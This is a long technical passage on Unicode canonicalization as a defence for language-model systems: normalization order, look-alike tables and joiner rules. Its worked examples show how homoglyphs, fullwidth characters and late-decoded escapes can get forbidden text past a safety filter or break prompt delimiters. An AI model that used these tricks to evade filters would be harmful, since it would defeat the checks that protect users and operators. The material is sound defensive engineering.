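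Any handling of writing direction has to come before all four steps, because step 1 deletes the controls that determine the display order and replacing look-alikes can change a character's direction. The Unicode Consortium warns that internalSkeleton, the part of the skeleton computation that replaces look-alikes, must run after reordering for the second reason. For example, a 1 stored after a Hebrew letter and a > appears to the left of that letter, but if the table has already turned the 1 into l, a left-to-right letter, it appears to the right.

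The order also matters for lowercasing. According to paultendo, the chat server Ergo computes a name's skeleton before lowercasing it because its developers found that the reverse order loses information about which characters look alike. For example, "paypaI", which ends in a capital I, has the skeleton "paypal". Lowercasing it first would give "paypai", which no longer resembles the real name.

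The German letter ß is a similar case. In 2021, a Unicode Consortium working group discussed why the table did not pair it with the Greek β. One member suspected the reason was a form of case folding that turns ß into "ss", and suggested adding the pair and withdrawing it if the tests failed.

### Repeating the chain until nothing changes

Programmers can also run the whole chain repeatedly until the text stops changing, as the standard for nicknames requires. If the process stops, the result is idempotent, because another run would change nothing. Repetition corrects the result of the wrong order in the é example, since NFC joins the letter and the accent on the second pass.

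Idempotence does not prove invariance, because it concerns one text and its own canonical form, while invariance compares two texts. Suppose a chain applies Unicode's look-alike table first and NFKC second. It turns "teſt", written with the old-fashioned long s, into "teft" and leaves "test" alone. Further passes change neither result, so the chain is idempotent on both words, but it gives different results for two spellings that NFKC treats as equivalent.

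If a single pass is invariant, repeating it does no harm, because every later pass starts from the same string. The defender still needs to limit the number of passes, because a table that maps a to b and b to a would otherwise swap them forever.

### Where NFKC and the look-alike table disagree

In Unicode 16.0 data, paultendo found 31 characters that NFKC and confusables.txt map to different letters or digits:

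| Characters | NFKC | confusables.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Long s (ſ) | s | f |
| 16 styled forms of capital I | I | l |
| 7 styled forms of 0 | 0 | O |
| 7 styled forms of 1 | 1 | l |

Neither is a mistake. NFKC identifies which letter a character is, and the table records which letter it looks like.

With the full table, the order changes the result only for the long s. It makes no difference for the other 30 characters because the table also maps ordinary I, 0 and 1 to l, O and l. But an English model needs a map that leaves ASCII characters unchanged, and with that map the order affects all 31. For example, if the 1 and 0 in "account10" are mathematical digits, applying NFKC first gives "account10" with ordinary digits, while applying the unmodified table entries first gives "accountlO".

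NFKC, or NFKD as in the four steps above, should therefore come before the table when a model reads the result. This order also turns the eighteenth-century printed form "Congreſs" into "Congress". The drawback is that a modern reader may misread "loſt" as "loft", while the model receives "lost".

No order of steps can guarantee protection against both swapping the long s (ſ) with s and swapping it with f. All three letters would need the same canonical form, which would make "lost" and "loft" the same word. A defender has to choose which swap to protect against or reject text that contains ſ.

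When NFKC runs first, the table's entries for these 31 characters never take effect. paultendo therefore publishes a shorter map, with 613 entries, for use after NFKC. If a programmer later removes the NFKC step, the shorter map lets fullwidth and mathematical letters through. A test that sends one such letter through the whole chain would reveal the missing step.

paultendo surveyed existing software and found no system that applied NFKC as part of the look-alike lookup. Rust deliberately uses NFC, because mathematicians may want π and its variant ϖ as separate names in one program, and NFKC merges them. For user names, the disagreement does little damage. A system that checks "ſteve" against the table looks for an existing "fteve" and misses "steve". It still blocks the impostor if it rejects every name that contains a listed look-alike.

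### The same string for the filter and the model

The disagreement matters more when two components canonicalize text with different maps. Suppose a safety filter applies the look-alike table and blocks requests that contain "steal", while the model's input goes through NFKC. An attacker writes "ſteal". The look-alike table turns it into "fteal", so the filter lets it pass, but NFKC turns it into "steal", which the model receives.

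The system should compute c(x) once and give that string to both the filter h and the model g. Their outputs are then h(c(x)) and g(c(x)), and neither can change when an attacker sends another listed variant of x. If only the filter reads c(x), the filter's decision stays the same across these variants, but the model's answer can still change. If only the model reads c(x), an attacker can hide a forbidden word from the filter by replacing one letter with a Cyrillic look-alike, and the canonicalizer then restores the word for the model.

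Text that reaches a model from other sources, such as web pages, files and the output of other programs, needs the same treatment as the user's message. Canonicalizing each piece separately is not enough, because the joined text may no longer be in NFC. This happens, for example, when one piece ends in e and the next begins with a combining acute accent. The system can put a line feed between pieces, or check after joining them that c(x) = x.

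### Characters that return after the check

A canonicalizer can only change characters that are present when it runs. Cyrillic а can appear in a web page's source as the escape sequence `&#x430;`, which is seven ASCII characters. If the canonicalizer runs on the source, it leaves "p&#x430;ypal" unchanged. A later component then decodes the sequence, and the model receives the Cyrillic letter.

The canonicalizer should run after the last decoder. Running it both before and after an additional decoder is safe only if the final pass covers all the text the model will receive. NFKC can also create new escape sequences, because it turns the fullwidth ampersand ＆ (U+FF06) into an ordinary &. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) gives the general rule that, in systems built around language models, decoded or transformed content stays untrusted until the system has classified it again.

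Checks for dangerous text can also run too early. UnicodeFYI's *The Unicode Odyssey · Chapter 8*, a guide to Unicode, describes web applications that search for "../" before normalizing the text. This sequence can give access to files outside the intended folder. If it is written with the fullwidth slash ／ (U+FF0F), it passes the search, and NFKC then turns it into "../".

The same thing can happen in a prompt. Suppose a system checks that an untrusted document contains no line of three backticks, then puts the document between two such lines. An attacker uses three fullwidth backticks (U+FF40) instead. If NFKC runs after the check, they become ordinary backticks and end the quotation early, so the rest of the document looks like part of the instructions. The system has to canonicalize the document, then check it, then add its own backticks.

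Programming languages can apply normalization too. As paultendo notes, Python applies NFKC to the names in a program but not to strings that the program passes to functions such as `getattr()`. A scanner that searches source code for `eval` can miss `ｅval`, with a fullwidth e, although Python treats them as the same name.

### Keeping the original text

The system should store the original text with the canonical version so that an investigator can see which characters an attacker used. The log should show unusual characters as code points, because a Cyrillic letter in "paypal" can look identical to a Latin one.

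The system can also compare x with c(x) and treat any difference as a warning. Many differences are innocent, such as a no-break space copied from a web page, so the log should record which characters changed. If the system sends the warning to the model, or applies a stricter filter in response, the answer can again depend on the variant, and the guarantee no longer holds for the whole system. The system can avoid this by sending the warning only to a log or a human investigator, after it has produced its answer.

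Some tasks need the exact original text. A program that highlights a suspicious word has to find the word's position in the user's text, which may differ from its position in the canonical text because characters were deleted. The program can record which original characters produced each canonical character. File names, passwords and digital signatures should not go through the canonicalizer, because changing one character can make them invalid.

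### Verifying the code

A step that replaces characters one at a time is easy to verify. A test program can run it on all 1,114,112 code points, including the 2,048 surrogates, which some encodings use in pairs and which never occur in valid UTF-8. For the table in the four-step chain, the program should check that:

- every listed invisible character maps to the empty string;
- all members of a look-alike group have the same replacement;
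- every replacement maps to itself;
- ASCII characters and combining marks stay unchanged.

It should also confirm that NFKD never produces a listed invisible character from a visible one. These checks hold for texts of any length only if the program treats each character separately, which a programmer has to confirm by reading the code.

Steps that depend on neighboring characters are harder to test exhaustively. There are about 1.24 trillion strings of two code points, and testing them at a million per second would take two weeks. That test would still miss the é failure, which needs three characters, and testing every three-character string at the same rate would take more than 40,000 years.

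The defender can use published tests for the individual steps. The Unicode Consortium's summary of version 18.0 lists NormalizationTest.txt for the normalization forms, and BidiTest.txt and BidiCharacterTest.txt for the Bidirectional Algorithm. A library that passes these tests probably carries out each step correctly, but they do not test the defender's chain of steps as a whole.

A program can test the chain by generating a text, applying random permitted edits and checking that the canonical form stays the same. Random characters from all of Unicode rarely interact, so the test should concentrate on those that do: a few letters, accents of different classes, invisible characters and look-alikes. Twelve such characters form only 3,257,436 strings of one to six characters, so a computer can test them all. This would find the é failure at once.

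Even so, the guarantee for the whole chain depends on a proof like the one above. The defender should also test the whole system by sending variants through its usual input path and recording the string that reaches the model, because a test of the canonicalizer alone would miss a decoder that runs after it.

### When Unicode changes

A new version of Unicode can change the canonical form of an old text. The risk is small for normalization because, according to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, properties that affect it cannot change once the Consortium has released a character. An older library may still leave a newly added character unchanged where a newer library would replace it. A defender can prevent that by rejecting code points that are unassigned in the chosen version.

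The look-alike table has no such protection, so the Unicode Consortium requires programs that update the table to rebuild any stored data that depends on it. If a service keeps a blocklist of skeletons, an update may give a blocked name a new skeleton that is not on the list. The service can rebuild the list only if it kept the original names.

In version 18.0, for example, a Unicode Consortium working group added an entry that replaces the double acute accent with two acute accents, which changed the skeleton of the Hungarian name "Győr". It also added the danda, the vertical stroke that ends a Hindi sentence, as a look-alike of the ASCII character |. That helps programs that compare strings, but a canonicalizer that updated its table automatically would start replacing the dandas in Hindi messages.

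The group also removed lines for characters that NFD replaces, such as the Kelvin sign, which becomes an ordinary K, and the Greek question mark, which becomes a semicolon. The official skeletons stay the same, because NFD runs before the lookup. But a program that looks up characters without normalizing them first will stop recognizing these look-alikes when it adopts the new file.

The procedure can also change. The Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #39 Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2024) revised the definitions of "skeleton" and "confusable" for version 16.0. In version 17.0, Davis and Suignard stated that the whole skeleton function was idempotent, but version 18.0 limits this claim to internalSkeleton. Tables before version 7.0 were not always idempotent because of production errors. The Unicode Consortium has assigned members to add more pairs of Chinese characters to the table.

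A system can also mix Unicode versions without anyone noticing. The look-alike table is usually a separate file, while the normalization function is often part of the programming language. paultendo notes that the two may come from different versions. The defender should record both versions with each stored canonical form. If several servers share the work, they should all switch to a new version together.

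## Look-alikes that the tables do not list

A canonicalizer's guarantee covers only the look-alikes in its table, but a defender usually also wants to claim that the table contains every character swap a reader would overlook. That second claim depends on fonts, text sizes and people, so only observation can support it.

### Fonts and readers

Even the best-known look-alikes are not identical in every font, and a table that only lists pairs cannot record how often they match. In *250,000 confusable pairs. 102 that matter for domain names*, paultendo compared the outlines of letters and found that Latin o and Cyrillic о were identical in 44 of 61 fonts, while Latin n and Cyrillic п were identical in only three of 60.

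Whether characters look alike can also depend on the font and formatting. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, gives examples from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, in *String Similarity Evaluation Data for the Devanagari Script* (2026). The combinations ख्न and ख्र look confusingly similar in most fonts, but not in the Mangal fonts on Windows. The letters ग and ॻ become hard to tell apart in underlined text, because the underlining hides the line beneath ॻ.

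An attacker may not need a close match. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes a way to alter course problems so that students can still read them but language models answer them incorrectly. The researchers looked for substitute characters that people read easily, asked the models to identify each one, and used those the models failed to recognize, including a variant of the digit 7.

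### The coverage of Unicode's table

Davis and Suignard write that confusability "cannot be an exact science" and that the data may change. They concentrated on collecting characters that Unicode allows in names and did not prioritize scripts in limited use. The complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia still "need special attention".

The table also has no entries for pairs of sequences that look alike only as a whole. The Tamil letters ஶ (sha) and ஸ (sa) normally look quite different, but on some common platforms the word "shri" looks exactly the same whichever of them it starts with. Merging the two letters everywhere would make "shri" safe but would also merge them in words where readers can tell them apart. A canonicalizer could instead replace the whole sequence of four code points, but that step depends on neighboring characters and needs its own proof.

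*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that Unicode's data lists many more look-alikes for some languages than for others. The paper studies watermarks, hidden signals that mark where a text came from, in 40 language varieties. These watermarks swap characters for look-alikes from Unicode's data, so their capacity depends on how many look-alikes are listed. An average English character can carry 4.78 bits, which corresponds to about 27 interchangeable forms. In the languages with the fewest look-alikes, an average character carries less than one bit, which corresponds to fewer than two forms.

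The gap exists partly because the hand-made table has few entries for Indian scripts and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Unicode also has far fewer compatibility variants, such as fullwidth and mathematical letters, for Indian scripts than for Latin. A low figure therefore doesn't measure how many look-alikes a script has.

Nemecek and colleagues could erase the watermark in every language by combining Unicode's skeleton with compatibility and white-space mappings. The proof predicts this result, because the watermark's characters came from the same data that the defense uses. A watermark or an attack that used unlisted look-alikes could survive.

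### Automated searches before 2026

Researchers have used software to look for missing entries since at least 2011, when one project compared about 6,200 characters by how well their images compressed together. *ShamFinder* (Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues, 2019) searched 52,457 characters that domain names can contain. It drew each character in one font as a black-and-white image of 32 × 32 pixels and counted two characters as homoglyphs if their images differed in at most four pixels. Removing characters with very little ink left 13,208 pairs, only 127 of which were also in Unicode's table.

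They also asked paid online participants to rate look-alikes of Latin letters from 1 ("very distinct") to 5 ("very confusing"). Pairs that differed by four pixels averaged 3.57, and those that differed by five averaged 2.57. This supports the cutoff for Latin letters, but more than two thirds of the characters in the new list are Korean syllables, which the participants did not rate. Participants also found some pairs from Unicode's table very distinct.

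Among 955,512 .com names with non-ASCII characters, Suzuki and colleagues found 436 possible imitations of popular names using Unicode's table alone, and 3,280 when they added the longer list.

In *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (2020), Deng, Linsky and Wright trained a neural network on images of 116,294 characters. Without labeled look-alikes, the network learned to treat images of one character in different fonts as similar and images of two randomly chosen characters as different. With a hand-picked threshold, it predicted 8,452 homoglyphs that Unicode had not recorded. Some were clearly wrong, and Deng and colleagues wrote that judging the quality of the predictions would take experts or surveys.

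In a test where half the pairs were known look-alikes, the network was right about 90% of the time. Searching all of Unicode is much harder because real look-alikes are rare. The 116,294 characters form about 6.8 billion pairs, so even one error per million pairs would produce nearly 7,000 false matches.

*GlyphNet* (2023) used a neural network to detect fraudulent domain names from images, without needing the genuine name for comparison. A detector like this can flag a fraudulent name, but canonicalization also requires identifying the letter that the look-alike replaced.

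### Font scans in 2026

The developer paultendo, whose library namespace-guard checks names for look-alikes, published a series of larger scans in 2026. *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt* started with 23,317 unlisted letters and numerals, leaving out Chinese and Korean characters. A program drew them in 230 fonts from a Mac, scaled all the images to the same size and compared them with the letters a to z and the digits 0 to 9. The scan found 793 characters that scored at least 0.7 on structural similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical images.

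Nearly half of these resemble l, i or j, because many scripts have a letter or numeral that is just a vertical stroke. Others have more complicated shapes. For example, the Gothic letter giba resembles x, and the Latin letter dum (U+A771), found in old manuscripts, is almost identical to d in the font Geneva. At least one of the finds, the mathematical sans-serif m (U+1D5C6), doesn't need a new entry if the canonicalizer applies NFKD first.

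The true number could be higher, because the computer had no font for 10,762 of the candidates and the program could not draw them. It could also be lower, because two thirds of the finds scored below 0.8, close to the 0.7 cutoff. Only 49 of 1,418 pairs already in Unicode's table reached that cutoff, so either the cutoff misses many look-alikes or the table contains many weak ones. *28 CJK and Hangul characters look like Latin letters* (paultendo), a follow-up scan, raised the total to 821.

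paultendo, in *When shape similarity lies*, then found a flaw in the method. Scaling every image to the same size hides differences that readers would notice at once. The Chinese character 丄 scored 0.852 against l, although it is 8.8 times as wide in running text. Of the original 793 characters, 154 differed from their Latin counterparts by more than a factor of two in width or height, which leaves 639.

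Another scan, paultendo's *248 cross-script confusable pairs that no standard covers*, compared 12 scripts with each other using 23.6 million image comparisons. It reports 563 similar pairs, 315 of them between Latin, Cyrillic and Greek. The title's claim that no standard covers the other 248 is overstated. One of the main examples is the Thai zero and the Devanagari zero, but Unicode's table maps both to Latin o, so they already have the same skeleton. Some other pairs look alike only when the characters stand alone. For example, the Arabic letter alef is a plain vertical stroke by itself but changes shape when joined to another letter.

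*"oy" is ѹ* reports the largest number. It compared the outlines of all 676 pairs of lowercase Latin letters with those of single characters in 245 fonts, and found 571,753 matches. The best match is the old Cyrillic letter ѹ (U+0479), whose outline in Helvetica is identical to that of "oy". But the cutoff was so loose that paultendo, who ran the search, describes most of the weaker matches as noise. Only 322 of the pairs matched closely in three or more fonts.

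One developer ran all these scans, using one operating system's fonts. The scans measured the similarity of images or outlines and involved no readers, so their results are better treated as candidates for review than as table entries.

The number of relevant pairs depends heavily on the purpose. paultendo later filtered 249,976 pairs of single characters, keeping only close matches between different scripts in which both characters are ones Unicode recommends for names. This left 102 pairs. Most were already known, but the Georgian letter ი (U+10D8) had no entry in version 17.0 of the table. It resembles o in four fonts and can appear in Georgian domain names. paultendo has submitted it to the Unicode Consortium.

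### Why a longer table can merge too much

A defender could add all these candidates to the table, but each new entry can lengthen a chain of look-alikes. The canonicalizer has to map every character in the chain to the same form, even when readers can easily tell the first and last apart.

Pixel differences like those counted in *ShamFinder* can add up. If A and B differ in four pixels, and B and C also differ in four, A and C can differ in as many as eight. After k such steps, the first and last characters can differ in up to 4k pixels, but readers found most pairs distinct at a difference of only five.

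Experts on each script graded pairs of characters from 1 (identical) to 5 (distinct) for ICANN's *String Similarity Evaluation Data* (2026). Latin n, Greek ν and Latin v belong to one set because the capitals of n and ν look the same and small ν looks like v. This makes "ana" and "ava" possible look-alikes, even though the experts did not consider n and v similar.

The same process puts h, n, v and the pair "ri" in one set. A canonicalizer that merged them would give "hot" and "not" the same form.

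ICANN can tolerate such sets because they only produce a first list of possibly confusing domain names. A program then calculates how similar the names are, and a human panel decides. Even so, ICANN left out the resemblance between the Thai letter ท and Latin n because it caused complications with other scripts. It asked the panel to check names containing ท by hand instead. Its experts had also missed many cases, and after a public consultation, machine analysis added 1,612 cases among Chinese characters.

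No panel corrects a canonicalizer's mistakes. If a defender merged every match in the list of two-letter look-alikes, ѹ would have the same form as "oy", "ay" and "uy", so "boy", "bay" and "buy" would become one word. A table that keeps ASCII fixed avoids this by giving ѹ a single replacement, such as "oy", but the guarantee then does not cover swaps between ѹ and "ay".

Software has had limited success in grouping look-alike characters. Deng and colleagues compared their method's sets with Unicode's on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The method scored 0.592, while leaving every character in its own set scored 0.430.

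### Accepting only a fixed repertoire

A defender can list the safe characters instead of trying to list every dangerous one. The system replaces the look-alikes in its tables, then rejects any text that still contains a character outside a fixed repertoire of accepted code points. This keeps unlisted look-alikes outside the repertoire from reaching the model, including any that future versions of Unicode introduce. The strictest level that Davis and Suignard define for names allows only ASCII.

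A small character set also makes it practical to search for the remaining look-alikes. The 172,808 characters in Unicode 18.0 form about 14.9 billion pairs. The 95 printable ASCII characters form only 4,465 pairs, so a person could inspect every one in the fonts that a service uses.

Allowing a large set of characters gives much less protection. According to Suzuki and colleagues, the general rules for domain names allowed 123,006 of the 137,928 characters in Unicode 12.0. The rules for Japan's .jp domain are stricter and exclude accented Latin letters, so nobody can register "ácm.jp". But Japanese is written with both Chinese characters and katakana, which include look-alikes such as 工 and エ. An attacker can therefore imitate 工業大学 ("institute of technology") using only permitted characters.

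A system for Japanese text needs a look-alike table as well as a repertoire. Unicode's table lists 工 and エ as look-alikes, but paultendo found no entry for the small katakana ヵ, which resembles the Chinese character 力.

Refusing a text blocks the whole message, so a programmer might prefer to replace each forbidden character with a placeholder such as a question mark, but this breaks the guarantee. If an attacker uses an unlisted look-alike for the first a in "paypal", the model receives "p?ypal" instead. The attacker cannot choose which unusual character the model receives, but can still choose where the question marks go. If all 40 letters of a sentence have unlisted look-alikes, the attacker can produce 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) different inputs by choosing which ones to replace.

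Deleting the forbidden characters can be worse. If an attacker writes "Do not pay" with unlisted look-alikes for all three letters of "not", the reader sees the full sentence, but the model receives only "Do" and "pay".

Refusal avoids both problems, but it guarantees only that each variant gets either the same answer or no answer. Character-recognition software could read the displayed text without a table, but it can misread letters.

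### Look-alikes within ASCII

Even the 95 printable ASCII characters include look-alikes. *GlyphNet* gives "cl" for d and 1 for l as typical substitutions in false names. Restricting text to ASCII permits all of these changes, and a hurried reader may miss many that a careful reader can see.

These swaps also depend on the font. The scan of letter pairs matched "rn" with m in 95 fonts, including Arial. It found no matches in fixed-width fonts, where two letters are always twice as wide as one.

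ICANN's experts graded four of these swaps as similar or closer. The last column of the table shows how English words would change if a canonicalizer merged these look-alikes.

| Swap | Grade | Effect of merging |
|---|---|---|
| i and l | 1, identical (because capital I can look like l) | "ail" and "all" become the same |
| m and rn | 2, highly confusable | "bum" and "burn" become the same |
| n and ri | 2, highly confusable | "vanes" and "varies" become the same |
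| w and vv | 3, similar | "savvy" becomes "sawy" |

Replacing "vv" with w would do little damage, because few English words contain "vv". The other three mergers would confuse many more words.

A rule based on neighboring characters can reduce the damage, but it is hard to make complete. A canonicalizer that changes 0 to o only between two letters corrects "c0de" but not "b00k", where each zero is next to another zero. Changing 0 to o in every word that contains a letter corrects "b00k" but also turns "10am" into "1oam".

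For visible swaps like these, a defender can use a certificate that covers a limited number of character edits. Replacing "o" with "0" is one edit, while replacing "m" with "rn" is two, a replacement and an insertion. A certificate for two edits would therefore cover two zeros or one "rn", but not a zero and an "rn" together, which take three edits.

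## What canonicalization does to text that needs these characters

Ordinary English needs no joiners, few accents and no letters from other alphabets, so canonicalization rarely harms it. In other languages, the same steps can change what a legitimate message means, and for some pairs of words no model can recover the lost distinction.

### Words that need a joiner

Davis and Suignard give three examples of words that look different without their non-joiner (U+200C) or joiner (U+200D). The table omits the "U+" before each code point.

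| Word | Code points | Result of deleting the joiner |
|---|---|---|
| Persian "a letter" | 0646 0627 0645 0647 200C 0627 06CC | The word means "names" |
| Malayalam "eyewitness" | 0D26 0D43 0D15 0D4D 200C 0D38 0D3E 0D15 0D4D 0D37 0D3F | The spelling is wrong |
| Sinhala "Sri Lanka" | 0DC1 0DCA 200D 0DBB 0DD3 0020 0DBD 0D82 0D9A 0DCF | "Sri" has an unacceptable shape |

In the Persian word, the non-joiner stops the letter heh (0647) from connecting to the alef after it. The Malayalam and Sinhala words each contain a virama (0D4D and 0DCA, respectively), a sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel and often makes software merge the consonant with the next one. The Malayalam non-joiner prevents this merger. The Sinhala joiner indicates that the consonants should take a particular joined shape.

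Only the Persian word becomes a different word. The other two become misspellings, which a model could still interpret correctly, though its tokenizer may split them into unfamiliar pieces.

The loss can also affect a model's output. *Beyond Vanilla Fine-Tuning* (2025), a study of translation between Sinhala, Tamil and English, found that the tokenizer software SentencePiece replaced the zero-width joiner with a space, which produced wrong output in languages that need the joiner, such as Sinhala, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers corrected the software, but the translation model they used, mBART50, had already learned from text without joiners, so they had to add a program that restores joiners in the most common places in its Sinhala output.

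Persian uses the non-joiner in plural endings, other affixes and compound nouns, according to *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025), but informal writers often leave it out or type a space instead. *Joint Persian Word Segmentation Correction and Zero-Width Non-Joiner Recognition Using BERT* (2020) notes that few people follow the official rules even in formal writing. This inconsistency is an argument for deleting the non-joiner, because the model would then receive the same string from writers who include it and writers who leave it out. Writers who type a space would still produce a different string.

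### Emojis

Many emojis are sequences held together by joiners. Di Cristofaro lists the code points of the emoji for a kiss between two women: U+1F469, U+200D, U+2764, U+FE0F, U+200D, U+1F48B, U+200D, U+1F469. A filter based on Default_Ignorable_Code_Point deletes the three joiners and the variation selector U+FE0F, which leaves a woman, a heart, a kiss mark and another woman. The same filter turns the emoji for a woman juggling into a person juggling followed by a female sign.

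A model can often guess the original text from what remains after canonicalization, but not when only the deleted characters distinguished it from other text. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag (U+1F3F4) followed by tag characters that identify the country. Without the tags, all three become the same black flag.

### Letters, accents and mathematical symbols

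Replacing Cyrillic and Greek letters with their Latin look-alikes turns some Russian and Greek words into English ones. Russian "сор" (litter) becomes "cop", and "РОТ" (mouth) in capitals becomes "POT". Greek "ΑΝ" (if) becomes "AN". Most words change only in part, because some of their letters have no Latin look-alike. "Россия" (Russia) becomes "Poccия", with four Latin letters and two Cyrillic ones. The model therefore sees the same kind of mixed spelling that an attacker would use in nearly every ordinary Russian sentence.

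Deleting combining marks after NFD removes more than European accents:

- Russian "мой" (my, with a singular noun) becomes "мои" (my, with a plural noun), because NFD splits й into и and a breve.
- Japanese "かぎ" (key) becomes "かき" (persimmon), because NFD splits off the two small strokes that distinguish gi from ki.
- Hindi "कुल" (total) becomes "कल" (yesterday or tomorrow), because the vowel sign U+0941 has the category Mn, like an accent.

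In mathematics, the style of a letter can be part of its meaning. Physicists often write a velocity vector as bold 𝐯 and its length, the speed, as plain v. NFKC turns the definition |𝐯| = v into |v| = v, where the vector and its length have the same symbol.

### A lower limit on errors

Some of this damage is unavoidable for any model behind the canonicalizer. Let P(x) be the probability that an honest user sends the text x. Suppose c(x) = c(z), but x and z have different correct answers. The model receives the same string for both, so it gives the same answer to both and must be wrong about at least one. Therefore

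error ≥ min(P(x), P(z))

Answering at random does not help. If the model gives the right answer for x with probability q, it can give the right answer for z with probability at most 1 − q. Its expected error on the two texts is then at least (1 − q)P(x) + qP(z), which is never below the smaller of P(x) and P(z).

When a canonicalizer merges many texts, the best possible model gives each canonical form the answer that is most often correct for it. The limit then becomes

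error ≥ sum over all canonical forms s of (P(s) − max over y of P(s, y))

Here P(s) is the total probability of the texts with canonical form s, and P(s, y) is the probability of those whose correct answer is y.

Suppose a Persian–English dictionary receives one word at a time, and 60 of every 10,000 lookups are for "names" and 40 are for "a letter" (these frequencies are invented). If the canonicalizer deletes the non-joiner, the two words become identical, and the dictionary's best strategy is to always return "names". The error rate is then at least 0.4% overall, and everyone who looks up "a letter" gets the wrong answer.

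This limit affects longer texts less because it applies only when two whole texts merge. "The postman brought a letter" would turn into "The postman brought names", which few people would write, so a model could learn to read it correctly. "She wrote a letter" and "She wrote names" are both plausible, so the limit still applies to them.

Any other defense with the same guarantee has the same limit. The defender can avoid it only by removing the insertion and deletion of non-joiners from the attacker's list of allowed edits. The defender can justify this for this Persian word because a Persian reader sees the difference.

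### Keeping joiners where they are visible

Unicode Technical Standard #39 has three rules for allowing joiners in names such as user names. Davis and Suignard write them as search patterns, which amount to the following:

- **A1:** A non-joiner may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in the Persian word. Marks that do not affect connections may come between them.
- **A2:** A non-joiner may stand between a virama and a following letter, if a letter also comes before the virama, as in the Malayalam word.
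- **B:** A joiner may follow a letter and its virama, unless a dependent vowel sign comes next. This allows the Sinhala word.

A canonicalizer can use these rules to delete every joiner they don't allow. English text then keeps its full protection against inserted joiners, because Latin letters neither connect in this way nor take a virama. In Persian text, the canonicalizer keeps a non-joiner between letters that connect, because it is visible there. It deletes a non-joiner after the letter re (U+0631), which never connects to the next letter, so the non-joiner is invisible.

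If an attacker puts a second non-joiner next to the one in "a letter", the word looks the same. But neither non-joiner fits rule A1, because each now has the other beside it instead of a letter. A canonicalizer that tests both against the original text deletes both, and the model receives "names". To prevent this, the canonicalizer should first delete other invisible characters, then merge all the non-joiners between two neighboring letters into one.

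The rules are too loose for Tamil. Davis and Suignard point out that Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, so most of the Tamil sequences that the rules allow look the same with and without one. Suppose a text has ten places where a joiner or a non-joiner may follow a virama without visible effect. An attacker can insert one, the other or neither at each place, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions that look identical. The canonicalizer passes them all to the model as different strings. Davis and Suignard suggest a tighter rule that allows only the one sequence that needs a joiner.

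None of the three rules covers emojis, so they need their own exception. A canonicalizer can keep the joiners in any sequence on Unicode's list of emojis. But if a reader's device has no picture for a sequence, it shows the separate emojis, just as it would without the joiners, so the guarantee fails for that reader.

Researchers who prepare text for language models use similar rules. *L3Cube-MahaPOS* (2026), a collection of grammatically labeled Marathi sentences, keeps joiners where they change a character's appearance and removes redundant ones. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) warns that deleting all zero-width characters can break Indic scripts and emojis, and recommends removing only the patterns that attackers use to encode hidden messages. That would do less damage but would not give invariance, because an attacker could still insert a single joiner outside those patterns.

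### Mixed-script tests

To preserve Russian text, a defender might replace Cyrillic look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. Davis and Suignard define a test for such words. Each character has a set of scripts that use it, and characters that many scripts share, such as digits, count as belonging to every script. A string is single-script if its characters' sets have at least one script in common, and mixed-script otherwise. The definition treats Japanese as one writing system, although Japanese text combines several scripts.

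This test detects "Сirсlе", which mixes three Cyrillic letters with Latin ones. It does not detect "Circle" written in mathematical letters, because Unicode treats those as shared between scripts. For the test to work on them, a canonicalizer should apply NFKC first.

The more serious gap is a word written entirely in the other alphabet. Each of the five letters in "scope" has a Cyrillic twin, which gives 32 spellings. A canonicalizer that maps Cyrillic letters to Latin only in mixed words turns the 30 mixed spellings into the Latin "scope" but leaves the all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре" unchanged. An attacker can therefore use that spelling to send the model a different string.

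The proof's condition fails at the last edit, because that permitted edit changes the canonical form. When four letters are Cyrillic and the e is still Latin, the canonical form is the Latin "scope". Replacing the e makes the word entirely Cyrillic, and its canonical form becomes the Cyrillic "ѕсоре".

A stricter test flags any single-script word that has a look-alike in another script. It catches the Cyrillic "ѕсоре", but also the English "scope" and the Russian "сор". Davis and Suignard warn that it is likely to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. For web addresses, the ending can help identify the suspicious ones. The Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is reasonable before the Russian ending .рф but suspicious before .com.

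Ordinary sentences have no such ending, but the canonicalizer can instead choose one target alphabet for the whole text by counting only letters without look-alikes, as described earlier. In an English paragraph, "ѕсоре" then becomes Latin, while a Russian paragraph keeps its Cyrillic letters. This restores the guarantee but damages texts that use both languages. For example, the Russian word "сор" in an English textbook would be changed to the Latin letters "cop".

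The standard also defines restriction levels, which let a system refuse names with certain mixtures of scripts. The table compares how these levels treat two examples, assuming the system otherwise allows the characters.

| Level | Scripts it accepts | "ѕсоре" (all Cyrillic) | "Toys-Я-Us" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII-only | ASCII characters only | refuses | refuses |
| Single script | One script or writing system | accepts | refuses |
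| Highly restrictive | Also Latin mixed with Chinese, Japanese or Korean | accepts | refuses |
| Moderately restrictive | Also Latin mixed with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic or Greek | accepts | refuses |
| Minimally restrictive | Any mixture | accepts | accepts |

Only the first level blocks every look-alike from another alphabet, but it also refuses all Russian text and the word "café". The other four accept both spellings of "scope", so they do not guarantee that every variant is either refused or given the same answer. These levels are intended for names. If applied to a whole message, the single-script level would refuse an English sentence that quotes one Russian word.

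### A separate canonicalizer for each language

Some characters need opposite treatment in different languages. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model, removes zero-width joiners after a pulli, the Tamil virama. *HelaBERT* (2026), a Sinhala model, keeps zero-width joiners and non-joiners but removes other invisible characters. The text-processing library *grapheme-kit* (2026) has separate rules for the two languages, and its Tamil rules remove both joiners and non-joiners.

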